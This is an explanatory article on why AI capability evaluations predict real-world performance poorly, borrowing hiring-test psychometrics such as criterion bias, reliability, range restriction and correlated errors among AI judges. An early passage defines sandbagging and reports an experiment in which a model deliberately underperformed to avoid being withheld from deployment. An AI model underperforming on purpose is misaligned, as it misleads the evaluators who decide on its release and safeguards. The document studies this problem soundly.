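# Why Capability Evaluation Stays Hard Even When the AI Is Not Sandbagging

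## What a capability test is supposed to predict

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. The most familiar kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets developers and buyers compare models. In looser evaluations, specialists may spend days probing a single model by hand. In both cases, evaluators score a limited sample of the system's work and draw conclusions about work that nobody has seen yet.

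Important decisions depend on that conclusion. A company choosing between two models may have little to go on besides their benchmark scores. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), warns that decisions about regulation, funding and deployment already rest on doubtful interpretations of benchmark results. Developers also use tests to decide whether to release a model, and with what restrictions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

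Such a test can mislead because the AI underperforms on purpose. Researchers call this sandbagging, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines it as the deliberate suppression or concealment of capabilities. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on AI "scheming", describes an experiment in which researchers told a model that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. The model did worse than when it was not told this, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform.

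Much of the difficulty would remain even if the AI tried its best on every question. There may still be too few questions, or they may have little to do with the work that comes later. Bengio and colleagues cite an example that doesn't depend on sandbagging, a study of language models that researchers had retrained to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

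Hiring has long had the same problem. Applicants who want a job have every reason to do well on the employer's test, yet early employment tests predicted job performance poorly. Psychologists have spent about a century finding out why.

### From a score to performance in use

In *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), Burden argues that the purpose of evaluation is prediction. Anyone who calls a system fit for purpose is predicting that it will do acceptably on future instances of the task. Burden separates performance, how well a system does on a particular test, from capability, the underlying property that produces the performance. If an agent solves 80% of a set of mazes, its owner has to infer from that score what size and kind of maze the agent can handle, and then predict how it will do on the mazes it meets in use. The score doesn't help with either step if the test mazes were trivially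 easy.

Personnel selection, the branch of psychology that deals with hiring tests, had trouble with this inference early on. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) traces the history. During the First World War, the US Army gave about 1.75 million men either the Army Alpha, a group intelligence test, or a version for men who could not read English. Employers took up testing after the war, but in the 1920s their tests fairly consistently failed to identify the workers who went on to do well. One study even found a negative correlation between intelligence scores and success in management.

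To notice a failure like that, an employer needs some record of how people did once they had the job. Bingham and Freyd's *Procedures in employment psychology* (1926) suggested quantity and quality of output, rate of advancement, and length of service. Psychologists use the term "criterion" for the measure that a test ought to predict. None of these measures is quite what an employer wants. Length of service, for example, may be long because a clerk could not find another job, not because the clerk was good at this one.

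In 1949 the psychologist Robert L. Thorndike used the term "ultimate criterion" for what a test is really meant to predict, defining it as "the complete final goal of a particular type of selection or training". It is an abstraction that any actual measure only approximates. For an AI that writes software, the ultimate criterion might be the value, over years, of the programs it helped to build. A researcher can only record more immediate results, such as whether the code ran or whether a reviewer accepted it. A measure used as the criterion may omit part of the performance that matters (criterion deficiency) or include unrelated factors (criterion contamination).

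The US Army Air Force's pilot selection tests in the Second World War show how much the choice of criterion matters. Some 61% of US air cadets had failed flight training between 1926 and 1935, so the Army Air Force built a battery of tests for choosing pilots. To check the battery, it sent 1,311 applicants into pilot training with no aptitude or temperament requirements. Slightly more than 70% of them dropped out or failed. The battery was very good at predicting who would get through training. Everyone in the lowest of nine score bands dropped out or failed, compared with 23.9% of those in the highest.

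Captain John Jenkins, who led a group of psychologists in the Navy's aviation programme, wanted to know whether the selection tests also identified good combat pilots. His group asked 2,872 experienced pilots in the Pacific to name two men they would gladly fly with and two they would not want on their wing. None of the tests predicted these ratings "to any marked degree", and the Army's combat data led to the same conclusion. The correlations may have been low partly because every man in the sample had already passed training, and a narrower range of candidates usually lowers a correlation. Even so, the tests had only ever been shown to predict success in training.

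The study of the 1,311 trainees used a predictive design, in which the researchers tested people before taking them on and measured the criterion later. A concurrent design tests people who already hold the job and compares their scores with their current performance, so the two designs differ in time lapse and in the employment status of the people tested (ACT, 2017). Concurrent studies are quicker and cheaper, but they cover only workers whom the employer hired and kept.

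Both designs carry over to AI. A predictive study scores a model before release and follows its work afterwards, while a concurrent study scores models already in use. The predictive design is awkward because developers replace models so often that the outcome data may arrive when the decision concerns a successor. It is also most informative when the people in charge ignore the score, as the Army did with its trainees, but no responsible developer would release a model that looked dangerous just to check the test.

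### How much a correlation is worth

The usual summary of such a study is the validity coefficient, the correlation between test scores and the criterion. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

A related quantity is reliability, the extent to which a measure gives the same result when repeated on another day, with another examiner or with another sample of tasks. The National Research Council reports that when Marine riflemen took hands-on tests twice, the reliability was .73 for land navigation and .25 for hand grenades. Because a man's first grenade score barely predicts his second, it is unlikely to predict much else about him.

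AI evaluations have this problem too, particularly where a person or another model grades the answers. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Of these, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. Caban chose the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

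A highly reliable test can still be invalid. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, point out that many language models tend to pick answers in certain positions in a multiple-choice list. If the right answers are in those positions, the scores will be consistently too high.

The National Research Council uses an invented group of 400 workers to show how useful a test with a given validity coefficient is. In this group, the correlation between test scores and job performance is .40, a value the Council describes as not unusual in practice.

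| Job performance | Low scorers | Middle scorers | High scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior | 2 | 16 | 15 |
| Above average | 11 | 24 | 30 |
| Adequate | 40 | 144 | 53 |
| Unacceptable | 47 | 16 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 100 |

An employer who rejected all the low scorers would avoid 47 of the 65 unacceptable workers, but would also turn away 53 people who would have done the job adequately or better, two of them superbly.

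There is a more compact way to see it. Suppose that scores and performance together follow a normal distribution with correlation r. The chance that someone with an above-median score is also an above-median performer is then

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

with the arcsine in radians. The formula comes from geometry. Rescale the data suitably, and score and performance become two directions separated by an angle whose cosine is r, with people scattered evenly all the way round the centre. The smaller the angle, the more of the people on the positive side of one direction are on the positive side of the other as well.

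When test scores correlate with performance at r = .30, the higher scorer of two candidates has about a 60% chance of being the better performer, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The chance rises to 67% at r = .50 and 75% at about r = .71. An employer who hires hundreds of people can profit a great deal from odds of 60 to 40 because the errors average out, but they don't average out for someone deciding about a single candidate or a single AI model.

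Correlation also ignores the overall level of scores, a limitation that matters more for AI than for hiring. Adding twenty points to every candidate's score would not change the validity coefficient, because it depends only on the candidates' relative standing. That is enough for a buyer who wants the better of two models, but a developer deciding whether one model can do a particular dangerous thing has to translate its score into an expected level of performance, as in the table. That translation needs its own outcome data.

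### Three kinds of evidence

Tracking outcomes is only one way to support a test. The 1978 US hiring guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010) distinguish criterion-related, content and construct validity. Under *General standards for validity studies* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2008), an employer could rely on a study of any of the three.

Criterion-related evidence, the kind described so far, shows that scores track outcomes. Truong and Koyejo's example from AI compares benchmark scores with ratings from Arena, a site where the public votes on which of two models gave the better answer. They then ask whether a crowd's preferences are a valid criterion for a model's quality, which is Thorndike's problem again.

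Content evidence shows that a test samples the important parts of the job, as a typing test does for a typist. Truong and Koyejo observe that a coding benchmark that only asks models to complete functions leaves out debugging, code review and the design of larger systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious gap in a benchmark that reuses problems from AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam's writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on the benchmark would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

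Construct evidence shows that a test measures the trait it is named after, such as reasoning. Tests of the same trait should rank candidates in much the same order, and tests of different traits should agree less. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias, fails both expectations. Ranking models by their accuracy on BBQ gave an order closer to their ranking on reasoning benchmarks than to their ranking on other bias benchmarks. A developer who reports BBQ accuracy as evidence about bias may therefore be reporting on reasoning.

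The kind of evidence a test needs depends on the claim it is used to support. In Stanford HAI's example, a test of arithmetic can support the claim that a model will work as a calculator, but can hardly support the claim that it is intelligent. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, makes the same point about hiring. It describes validation as an argument that connects a job, a measure, a criterion and a decision, so a score has no validity apart from its use. A coding score might justify buying a model to suggest a programmer's next line of code, but not letting the same model maintain a payment system unattended.

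Criterion-related evidence is the strongest kind for decisions about release or purchase, because only it checks the prediction against what happened. Content and construct evidence give reasons to expect that the prediction will hold. Evaluators rely mostly on these two when they have no outcome data, which is often the case in AI.

### How often AI benchmarks come with evidence

Bean and colleagues measured how much of this evidence AI benchmark makers provide. They searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, mostly from 2020 to 2024, and narrowed them down to 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then reviewed each article using the same list of questions.

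Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the articles, but the standard was low. An article could meet it by using real-world tasks, or if its authors suggested that their design captured what users want better than earlier ones did. Only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, which is the closest the review comes to criterion-related evidence and still falls well short of a correlation with outcomes. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so in most of them a reader could not tell a real difference between two models from noise.

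The review's percentages are approximate. Two experts coded the same article in 46 cases, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged .524, which is moderate. The sample also stops in 2024 and leaves out AI companies' internal tests, so practice may be better elsewhere or may have improved since. Desai and colleagues, writing in September 2026, did not find much improvement. The standard way to check a new test is to compare it with an already validated one, but they judged that few, if any, AI benchmarks qualified, so they compared 56 unvalidated benchmarks with one another.

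## Measurement theory: flawed outcome records and selected samples

Evaluators who do collect outcome data for a benchmark still have to interpret the correlation between scores and outcomes. A low correlation may mean that the benchmark is poor, that the outcome records are bad, or that the models in the study were too similar for any test to distinguish them. Bad records can also produce a high correlation. Psychologists worked out most of the arithmetic for these problems between 1900 and 1950, and none of it depends on the candidates being people.

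### Four faults in an outcome record

In *The theory and classification of criterion bias* (1950), Brogden and Taylor complained that psychologists insisted on validating their tests but made little effort to construct sound criteria. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology's teaching guide, *Criterion Theory and Development*, lists four kinds of bias adapted from their paper. Criterion deficiency and criterion contamination are the best known. Scale unit bias means that equal steps in the record stand for unequal steps in performance, for example when the difference in performance between ratings of 1 and 2 is far larger than the difference between 4 and 5. Criterion distortion means combining several records with the wrong weights.

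The choice of weights in a performance score can change how good a test looks as a predictor. The Marine riflemen's hands-on score gave 60% of the weight to basic infantry tasks, 25% to live rifle fire and 15% to more advanced tasks. According to the National Research Council, the aptitude score used to assign recruits to infantry jobs correlated .51 with land navigation but only .13 with live fire. Shifting weight from live fire to navigation would therefore have made the aptitude test look better. The Council did not object to the weights, which came from experts' judgements of each task's importance. Anyone who combines "the code ran" and "a colleague could maintain it" into one score for an AI programmer also has to judge how much each matters.

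Leaving part of the outcome out of the record can do more damage. Suppose half of a programming assistant's value lies in writing code that runs and half in writing code that other people can maintain, and the two are uncorrelated across models. A benchmark correlates .60 with the first half and zero with the second. Its correlation with the whole is .60/√2, or .42, but a study that records only whether the code ran would report .60. A second benchmark that correlates .60 with maintainability and zero with running code is equally useful, but the same study would report a correlation of zero.

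Employers who distrust supervisors' opinions often turn to sales or production figures. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, recounts critics' objections that these figures cover only part of the job and depend on working conditions outside the worker's control. For example, a salesperson with a rich territory sells more. Gottfredson also points out that researchers can check a test against a criterion such as sales, but generally have no further standard against which to check the criterion. They have to defend it with an argument about what the organisation wants.

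### Random error

Random error in the outcome record is the easiest fault to deal with. Treat a supervisor's rating as the sum of the worker's true performance and an error that is unrelated both to performance and to the test. The reliability of the ratings is then the share of their variance that comes from true performance. The error adds nothing to the covariance between test scores and ratings, but it does widen the spread of the ratings, and a correlation is the covariance divided by the two spreads. It follows that

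observed r = true r × √(criterion reliability).

The meta-analysis *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* put the average reliability of supervisors' overall ratings, measured by how well different supervisors agree, at .52. A test that correlates .50 with true performance would correlate only .50 × √.52 = .36 with such ratings. With a criterion whose reliability was .80, the correlation would be .45.

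Researchers also use the formula in reverse, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability to get what they call the correction for attenuation. The National Research Council favours correcting for errors in the criterion but not for errors in the test. An employer wants to predict performance in general, not one supervisor's opinion of it, so it makes sense to correct for noise in the ratings. But the employer has to make decisions with the test as it is, noise included. By the same reasoning, an estimate of how useful a benchmark is to a buyer should not correct for errors caused by having too few questions.

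Correcting for unreliability can help show whether noise explains a poor result. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked 25 language models 300 questions about their own behaviour, such as how often they refuse requests. Human raters then judged samples of the models' writing on five traits. The reliability of these ratings ran from .31 to .62, so even a perfect questionnaire could not have correlated with them at more than about .55 to .78, depending on the trait. The average correlation between the questionnaire and the ratings was .09. Correcting for unreliability in both measures left the correlations for four of the five traits near zero, so noisy ratings can't explain the questionnaire's failure on those traits. The exception was wordiness, where the correlation rose from .40 to .71.

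Random error in the criterion is also fairly harmless when choosing between tests. It shrinks every test's correlation with the criterion by the same factor, so, as Gottfredson notes, a less reliable criterion leads to the same choice of tests as a more reliable one if the sample is large enough. But AI studies rarely have large samples of models. With 25 models, an observed correlation of .50 has a 95% confidence interval of about .13 to .75. If noise cuts that correlation to .36, the interval is about −.04 to .66, and the researcher can no longer rule out that the test predicts nothing.

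### Errors that favour the test

Contamination is worse because the error may be related to the test. Imagine an outcome record in which half the variance is real performance and half comes from some unrelated influence. If both halves are on a standard scale, the record is their sum divided by √2, and the test's correlation with the record is

(r with performance + r with the influence) / √2.

| Test's correlation with performance | Test's correlation with the influence | Correlation that the study reports |
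|---|---|---|
| .40 | 0 | .28 |
| .40 | .60 | .71 |
| 0 | .60 | .42 |

When the test is unrelated to the influence, contamination acts like random error and makes the test look worse than it is. When the two correlate at .60, a mediocre test looks excellent. The test in the last row has no value, yet the study would rank it above the test in the first row.

Repeating the measurement won't expose the unrelated influence if it is the same each time. The record will then be highly reliable, and reliability is usually the only property of a criterion that a researcher can calculate. Correcting for attenuation would inflate the correlation further.

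With people, the classic case is a supervisor who has seen the test scores. In SIOP's example, someone rates an employee's decision-making after learning that the employee came top in a test of critical reasoning. The rating may reflect the score as much as the decisions. *Potential Sources of Criterion Bias in Supervisor Ratings Used for Test Validation* (Lefkowitz and Battista, 1995) also found that how much supervisors liked their subordinates was very strongly associated with their ratings, independent of the employees' ability. Liking inflates a test's validity only if the test also favours likeable people, as an interview might.

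It is less clear how much harm knowledge of the scores does in practice. *Meta-Analysis of Assessment Center Validity* (Gaugler, Rosenthal and colleagues, 1987) pooled 107 validity coefficients for assessment centres, where observers watch candidates, mostly managers, do a series of exercises. Validity was not detectably different in studies where knowledge of the assessment results could have affected the criterion. But the meta-analysis recorded only whether contamination was possible, which is a crude proxy for whether it occurred. Validities were highest where the criterion was a rating of the manager's potential. Assessors and bosses may share an idea of what a promising manager is like, which would raise the correlation whether or not that idea was right.

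Contamination can also come from the format of a test. The US military's aptitude battery in the 1980s was a written multiple-choice test. For 13 Army and Marine Corps jobs, researchers compared its scores with two criteria, a written test of job knowledge and a hands-on test of the work. The aptitude scores correlated more highly with the written criterion in all 13. People who read quickly and are good at multiple-choice tests would do well on both written tests, and the National Research Council warned that part of the correlation might be spurious. Some of the gap may also arise because written tests tend to be more reliable. For one Navy job, the Council estimated a reliability of .72 for the hands-on measure and assumed .85 for the written one. That difference alone would make the correlation with the written measure about 9% higher.

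In AI, the danger is greatest when the same language model grades both the benchmark and the outcome. Developers often use a model as a judge because human graders are slow and expensive. If the judge overrates a certain style of answer, models that write in that style will score well on both the benchmark and the outcome record, and the benchmark will seem to predict performance.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

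Kim and colleagues then used one model as the judge, marking the other models' answers against its own. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. This overstatement was often largest for models from the judge's own company. Models stronger than the judge lost marks on questions that they got right and it got wrong. *Play Favorites* (2025) also found that AI judges tend to favour their own answers and those of related models, after allowing for some judges being more generous than others.

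Contreras comes close to demonstrating this directly. For responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, models' descriptions of themselves on a questionnaire correlated .53 with ratings of their answers by a panel of AI judges, but only .18 with human ratings. A researcher who had used only AI judges would have concluded that the questionnaire worked. The finding is tentative because it concerns only one of the study's five traits, the difference is only just statistically significant (p = .04), and a questionnaire about behaviour is not a capability test.

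Adding judges whose errors are correlated provides less evidence than adding independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied ten AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of .206. The effective number of independent judges is the actual number, n, divided by 1 + (n − 1) times that correlation. Here that is 10/2.85, or about 3.5, so even when all ten agreed, they provided only as much evidence as three or four independent judges. Judges from different model families, or with different prompts, still made many of the same errors. It is safer to get the outcome from a source other than AI judges, such as customers who haven't seen the benchmark scores or a direct check that the delivered program works.

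### Leaked questions are a different problem

In machine learning, "contamination" usually means that test questions have leaked into a model's training data. A model that has memorised the answers gets a higher score than its ability warrants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most developers do not track or disclose contamination.

Training-data contamination is a fault in the test, not in the outcome record as criterion contamination is. If leaked questions raised every model's score equally, the correlation between scores and performance would not change. More often, some models will have seen more of the questions than others. If these differences account for half the variance in scores and are unrelated to real ability, a test that would have correlated .40 with performance without them correlates .28.

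That is the same figure as in the first row of the table, but it calls for a different response. If the criterion is contaminated, the study may have undervalued a good test, and the researcher needs better outcome records. If the questions have leaked, the test has become worse, and the buyer needs new questions. The two faults can also occur together. If a researcher uses a second public benchmark as the outcome measure and some models have memorised both benchmarks, those models will score higher on both and the correlation will be too high.

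### Samples that have already gone through selection

A test can also look bad when the outcome records are perfect, because employers only see the work of people they hired. Psychologists call choosing people by their test scores direct range restriction, and its effect is easy to derive. If scores and performance are standardized and have correlation r among all applicants, each person's performance is r times their score, plus a remainder with variance 1 − r² that is unrelated to the score.

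Now hire only high scorers. The slope that relates score to performance is still r, and the remainder varies as much as before. Only the spread of the scores has changed, from 1 to some smaller number u, the standard deviation among those hired divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. The variance of performance is now u²r² + 1 − r². Since a correlation is the slope times the spread of the scores, divided by the spread of performance, the new correlation is

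r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²).

If an employer hires the top 10% of applicants by test score, and scores follow a normal distribution, the cut-off is 1.282 standard deviations above the mean and the people hired average 1.755 above it. The variance of their scores is 1 + 1.282 × 1.755 − 1.755², or about .17 of the applicants' variance, so u, the ratio of the standard deviations, is about .41. A test that correlates .50 with performance among applicants then correlates .41 × .50 / √(.75 + .17 × .25), or about .23, among the people hired. The test predicts each person's performance as accurately as before, but their scores are more alike, so the part of performance it doesn't predict accounts for more of the differences between them.

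In *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, Dunbar and Linn (1991) calculated the effect for different degrees of selection. They included a second test that correlates .50 with the first but that the employer does not use for hiring.

| Share of applicants hired | u | Correlation with performance: test used for hiring | Correlation with performance: second test |
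|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | .50 | .45 |
| 70% | .70 | .38 | .37 |
| 50% | .60 | .33 | .35 |
| 30% | .52 | .29 | .33 |
| 10% | .41 | .23 | .31 |
| 5% | .37 | .21 | .30 |

The test used for hiring is the better of the two, but when the employer hires 60% of applicants or fewer, it looks worse in a comparison based on existing staff. An employer who relied on that comparison would replace it with the inferior test.

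The second test also loses some of its correlation, although nobody used it for hiring. This is indirect restriction, in which selection on one measure narrows the range of related measures. It is usually milder than direct restriction. *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations* (Sackett, Lievens and colleagues, 2007) gives an example in which a test, an outcome and a third measure all correlate .50 with one another. Keeping the top half on the test cuts its correlation with the outcome to .33, while keeping the top half on the third measure cuts it to .41.

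The correlation between two tests can fall much more. If an employer adds together the scores on two tests that correlate .50 and keeps the top half of candidates, the correlation among those selected falls to .05, because candidates who did badly on one test were selected only if they did very well on the other. If the tests are uncorrelated among all candidates, the correlation among those selected is −.47. Sackett and colleagues saw this effect in data on 1,787 medical and dental students in Belgium, whose admission depended on a combined score. The students' scores in science knowledge and cognitive ability correlated only .13. Allowing for this selection raised the estimate to .46.

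### Who does the selecting in AI

Developers train many candidate models and variants and release those that score well. Customers then adopt models from the top of the rankings. Outcome data therefore exist mainly for models that did well on tests, just as there are no combat records for pilots who failed training.

The public may not see the first round of selection. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) considers leaderboard claims made after a private choice among several related models, in one case a family of 27. If 27 variants are equally capable and their scores differ only through independent random errors, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors too high. The excess is smaller in practice because variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Even so, a released model's score will probably be somewhat too high,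 and it will also come from a narrow range.

Releases and purchases depend on price, speed and safety testing as well as benchmark scores, so the restriction in AI is mostly indirect. When developers choose by average score across several benchmarks, strong coding can make up for weak mathematics, which also creates the conditions that Sackett and colleagues describe. Researchers who judge benchmarks by how well they agree with one another then risk underestimating that agreement. Benchmarks do seem to agree less among frontier models. In *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026), a set of benchmarks amounted to about two independent measures across 295 models but nearly five among the 148 at the frontier.

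### Mixing old and new models

The opposite mistake is to study a sample more varied than the models a buyer would choose between. This is an easy mistake in AI research, because old models remain available for testing and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds that scores rise steeply with release date.

An extreme case shows how much this can matter. Take equal numbers of old and new models. Within each group, the benchmark has no correlation with performance. The new models are better than the old ones by two standard deviations, on the benchmark and in performance alike. For a gap of d standard deviations, the difference between the groups adds d²/4 to the variance of each measure and the same amount to their covariance, so the correlation in the combined sample is

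(d²/4) / (1 + d²/4).

With d = 2 this is .50, and with d = 3 it is .69. The benchmark distinguishes old models from new ones, as the release date also does, but it doesn't help someone choose between two new models.

*BenchScope* (2026) reports a reversal of this kind between MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning. Across a wide range of model sizes, their correlation is about +.5, because larger models tend to do better at both. Among models with 14 to 35 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), it is −.68. Size may not be the whole explanation. The negative figure comes from a subset of 188 models, and within the subset as a whole the correlation stayed negative when the researchers held size constant. How models got into the sample could have contributed, as it did with the Belgian students.

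Both figures are valid, but for different decisions. Someone deciding whether to replace a small old model with a large new one should use the correlation from the wide sample. A company choosing between this year's leading models needs the correlation among models like those, which will usually be lower.

### Undoing the restriction, and when that fails

In principle, a researcher can recover the correlation in the full group by solving the restriction formula for r. This standard correction for direct restriction turns .23 back into .50 when u is .41. Dunbar and Linn describe a check of such corrections on real data from seven Navy training schools. The researcher knew the correlation for all students who completed each course, discarded between 10% and 90% of them by test score, and tried to recover the original correlation from the rest. Corrected correlations were generally closer to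 the true values than uncorrected ones, though they were often too high.

The correction goes wrong if the selection was not by test score alone. Le and Schmidt (2006) say that range restriction is almost always indirect, although the formula for direct restriction is by far the most widely used. When the restriction is indirect, that formula usually corrects too little. In an example from Dunbar and Linn, selection on a closely related measure reduced a true correlation of .60 to .41, and the usual formula raised it only to .54. A formula for indirect restriction gave .59, but it requires knowing what the selection was based on and having data on it. For two tests that both count towards a combined score, the usual formula barely helps. In Sackett and colleagues' example, it raises the correlation from .05 to .07, when the true figure is .50.

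The formula also depends on a straight-line relationship between score and performance, with the same scatter at every level. If performance rises more steeply with score at the top than elsewhere, a researcher who sees only the top will overestimate the correlation in the full group. This could happen with a benchmark that has become too easy, where the best models all score between 95% and 99% and each point represents a large difference in ability. The correction will be too small if the line is flatter at the top and too large if there is less scatter there. Plotting the data can reveal some of these problems, but only within the observed range.

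Small samples also make corrected correlations imprecise. With 100 people and a u of about .42, Dunbar and Linn put the standard error of an observed correlation of .23 at .095. Correcting the correlation to .50 raises the standard error to .160, and the researcher would need about 185 more people to regain the original precision. With 25 AI models, the standard error would be roughly .32, and a 95% interval around .50 would run from below zero to above one.

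Finally, the researcher has to know how much scores vary in the unselected group. In hiring, that group is the applicants, but in AI it is much harder to define. It might be every model that a developer trained last year, or every model that a particular customer could buy, and each choice gives a different u and a different answer. Dunbar and Linn also describe a method that first estimates each candidate's chance of selection and then adjusts for it when predicting the outcome. This method requires scores for the rejected candidates, which in AI would be the models that developers decided not to release.

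Most validation studies have both unreliable criteria and restricted samples, and correcting for the two together can change a result considerably. Brown, Oswald and Converse (2017), in *Estimating Operational Validity Under Incidental Range Restriction*, work through a study with an observed correlation of .30, in which selection has halved the spread of test scores. Correcting for this restriction raises the correlation to .53. If the criterion also has a reliability of .60 among the people selected, the fully corrected correlation is .64. The order of the corrections matters because selection also lowers the criterion's reliability, which would be .69 among all applicants. A researcher who corrects for restriction first and then uses .60 instead of .69 will get a figure that is too high. Even when done correctly, the corrections account for more than half of the .64, and psychologists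 disagree about how far to apply them to hiring studies.

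## Validation studies of hiring tests

Cognitive ability tests are the most studied hiring tests, with thousands of validation studies. The leading estimate of their correlation with job performance was .51 in 1998. A 2022 revision lowered it to .31, and a meta-analysis of studies from this century found .22. Newer data account for part of the drop. Much of the rest comes from a dispute about how to correct the old data for range restriction.

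### Whether validity carries over from one job to another

Psychologists noticed in the 1920s that the same test could predict performance well at one company and badly at another, even when the jobs looked identical. They concluded that the jobs must differ in ways too subtle for a job description to capture, a belief they called situational specificity. It lasted from about 1925 into the 1970s (DeGeest and Schmidt, 2011, *The impact of research synthesis methods on industrial–organizational psychology*). The belief was expensive because it implied that every employer needed its own validation study.

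Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, blamed most of the disagreement between validation studies on small samples. A typical study had 40 to 70 employees. If a test correlates .30 with performance everywhere, 95% of studies of 50 people will find a correlation between about .02 and .53. Only a little over half of the results will be statistically significant. Someone who read ten such studies would think the test worked in some places and not in others.

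In the late 1970s Schmidt and Hunter began to pool studies in a way that allowed for this. They calculated the variance of the correlations across studies, then subtracted the variance expected from sampling error and from differences in reliability and range restriction. Any variance left over might reflect real differences between workplaces. In one example from DeGeest and Schmidt, 16 studies of a clerical test reported correlations from .02 to .39, and only half were significant. Sampling error accounted for 98% of the variance. After corrections, the mean correlation was .32, with a standard deviation of .01.

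The idea that a test's validity carries over between settings became known as validity generalization. The clerical example makes this idea look more certain than it is, because a spread calculated from only 16 correlations is a rough estimate. The data are also compatible with the test's validity really varying between workplaces, with a standard deviation of up to roughly .1.

Schmidt and Hunter also said that validity varied little even between different kinds of job. That is hard to reconcile with their main source on cognitive ability, a study for the US Department of Labor of more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. In that study, validity was .58 for professional and managerial jobs, .51 for jobs of medium complexity, .40 for semi-skilled jobs and .23 for completely unskilled ones. The famous .51 is the figure for the middle group, which covers 62% of American jobs.

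Pooling also revealed real differences that no one could see in single studies. For job interviews, sampling error and the other corrections could not explain all the variation between studies, and DeGeest and Schmidt credit this with prompting some of the first research on interview structure. In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every applicant the same questions and scores each answer, while in an unstructured one the interviewer improvises. Structured interviews predicted performance considerably better.

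### The estimates before and after the revision

Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 article ranked 19 selection methods and became the standard reference, with more than 6,500 citations by 2023. Its figures are correlations with overall job performance, usually rated by a supervisor, and most are corrected for both unreliable ratings and range restriction. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues compared these figures with their own estimates from the year before.

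| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Standard deviation between settings | Lower 80% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | .51 | .42 | .19 | .18 |
| Job knowledge tests | .48 | .40 | .13 | .23 |
| Biographical questionnaires, scored from past data | .35 | .38 | .09 | .26 |
| Cognitive ability tests | .51 | .31 | .14 | .13 |
| Integrity tests | .41 | .31 | .20 | .05 |
| Unstructured interviews | .38 | .19 | .16 | −.01 |
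| Years of job experience | .18 | .07 | .11 | −.07 |

Work samples topped the 1998 list at .54 but dropped to .33. Most of the methods that now lead the table are built around a particular job, whereas an ability test is the same for everyone.

The last two columns show how much validity varies between settings after removing sampling error. Validity falls below the lower 80% bound in one setting out of ten. For structured interviews the bounds are .18 and .66, and Sackett and colleagues suggest thinking of their validity as ".42, plus or minus .24". The higher-scoring of two candidates is the better performer 56% of the time when validity is .18, and 73% of the time when it is .66. An employer who reads only the average can't tell which of these to expect.

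Some of this spread exists because tests with the same name can differ greatly. Two companies may both run structured interviews, but one has based its questions on a careful study of the job and the other has written them quickly. Assessment centres predicted better when the assessors included both psychologists and managers than when they were all of one kind. The criterion also varies. One firm's rating of "overall performance" may include helpfulness to colleagues while another's covers only output, and published studies often don't report what the rating covered. Given this spread, a cautious employer might choose the biographical questionnaire over the interview because its lower bound is .26, even though its average is slightly lower.

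Neither side of the old dispute was quite right. Cognitive ability has some positive correlation with performance in nearly every setting, which situational specificity did not predict. But the size of the correlation varies by setting, so an employer can't use the average to determine how large it is in their own.

### The case for lowering the estimates

Sackett and colleagues object to where earlier researchers got the numbers they put into the formulas for range restriction, not to the formulas themselves.

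Correcting for range restriction requires the spread of test scores among both applicants and the people hired. Most validation studies don't report both, so researchers who pooled studies averaged the restriction in the few that did and applied that average to the rest. Those few were generally predictive studies, because concurrent studies have no applicant scores. Restriction can be severe in predictive studies, where the employer has often used the test to decide whom to hire, but it is usually small in concurrent studies, where the employer hired the workers by some other method. About 80% of the pooled studies were concurrent, so a large correction went mostly to studies that needed little or none.

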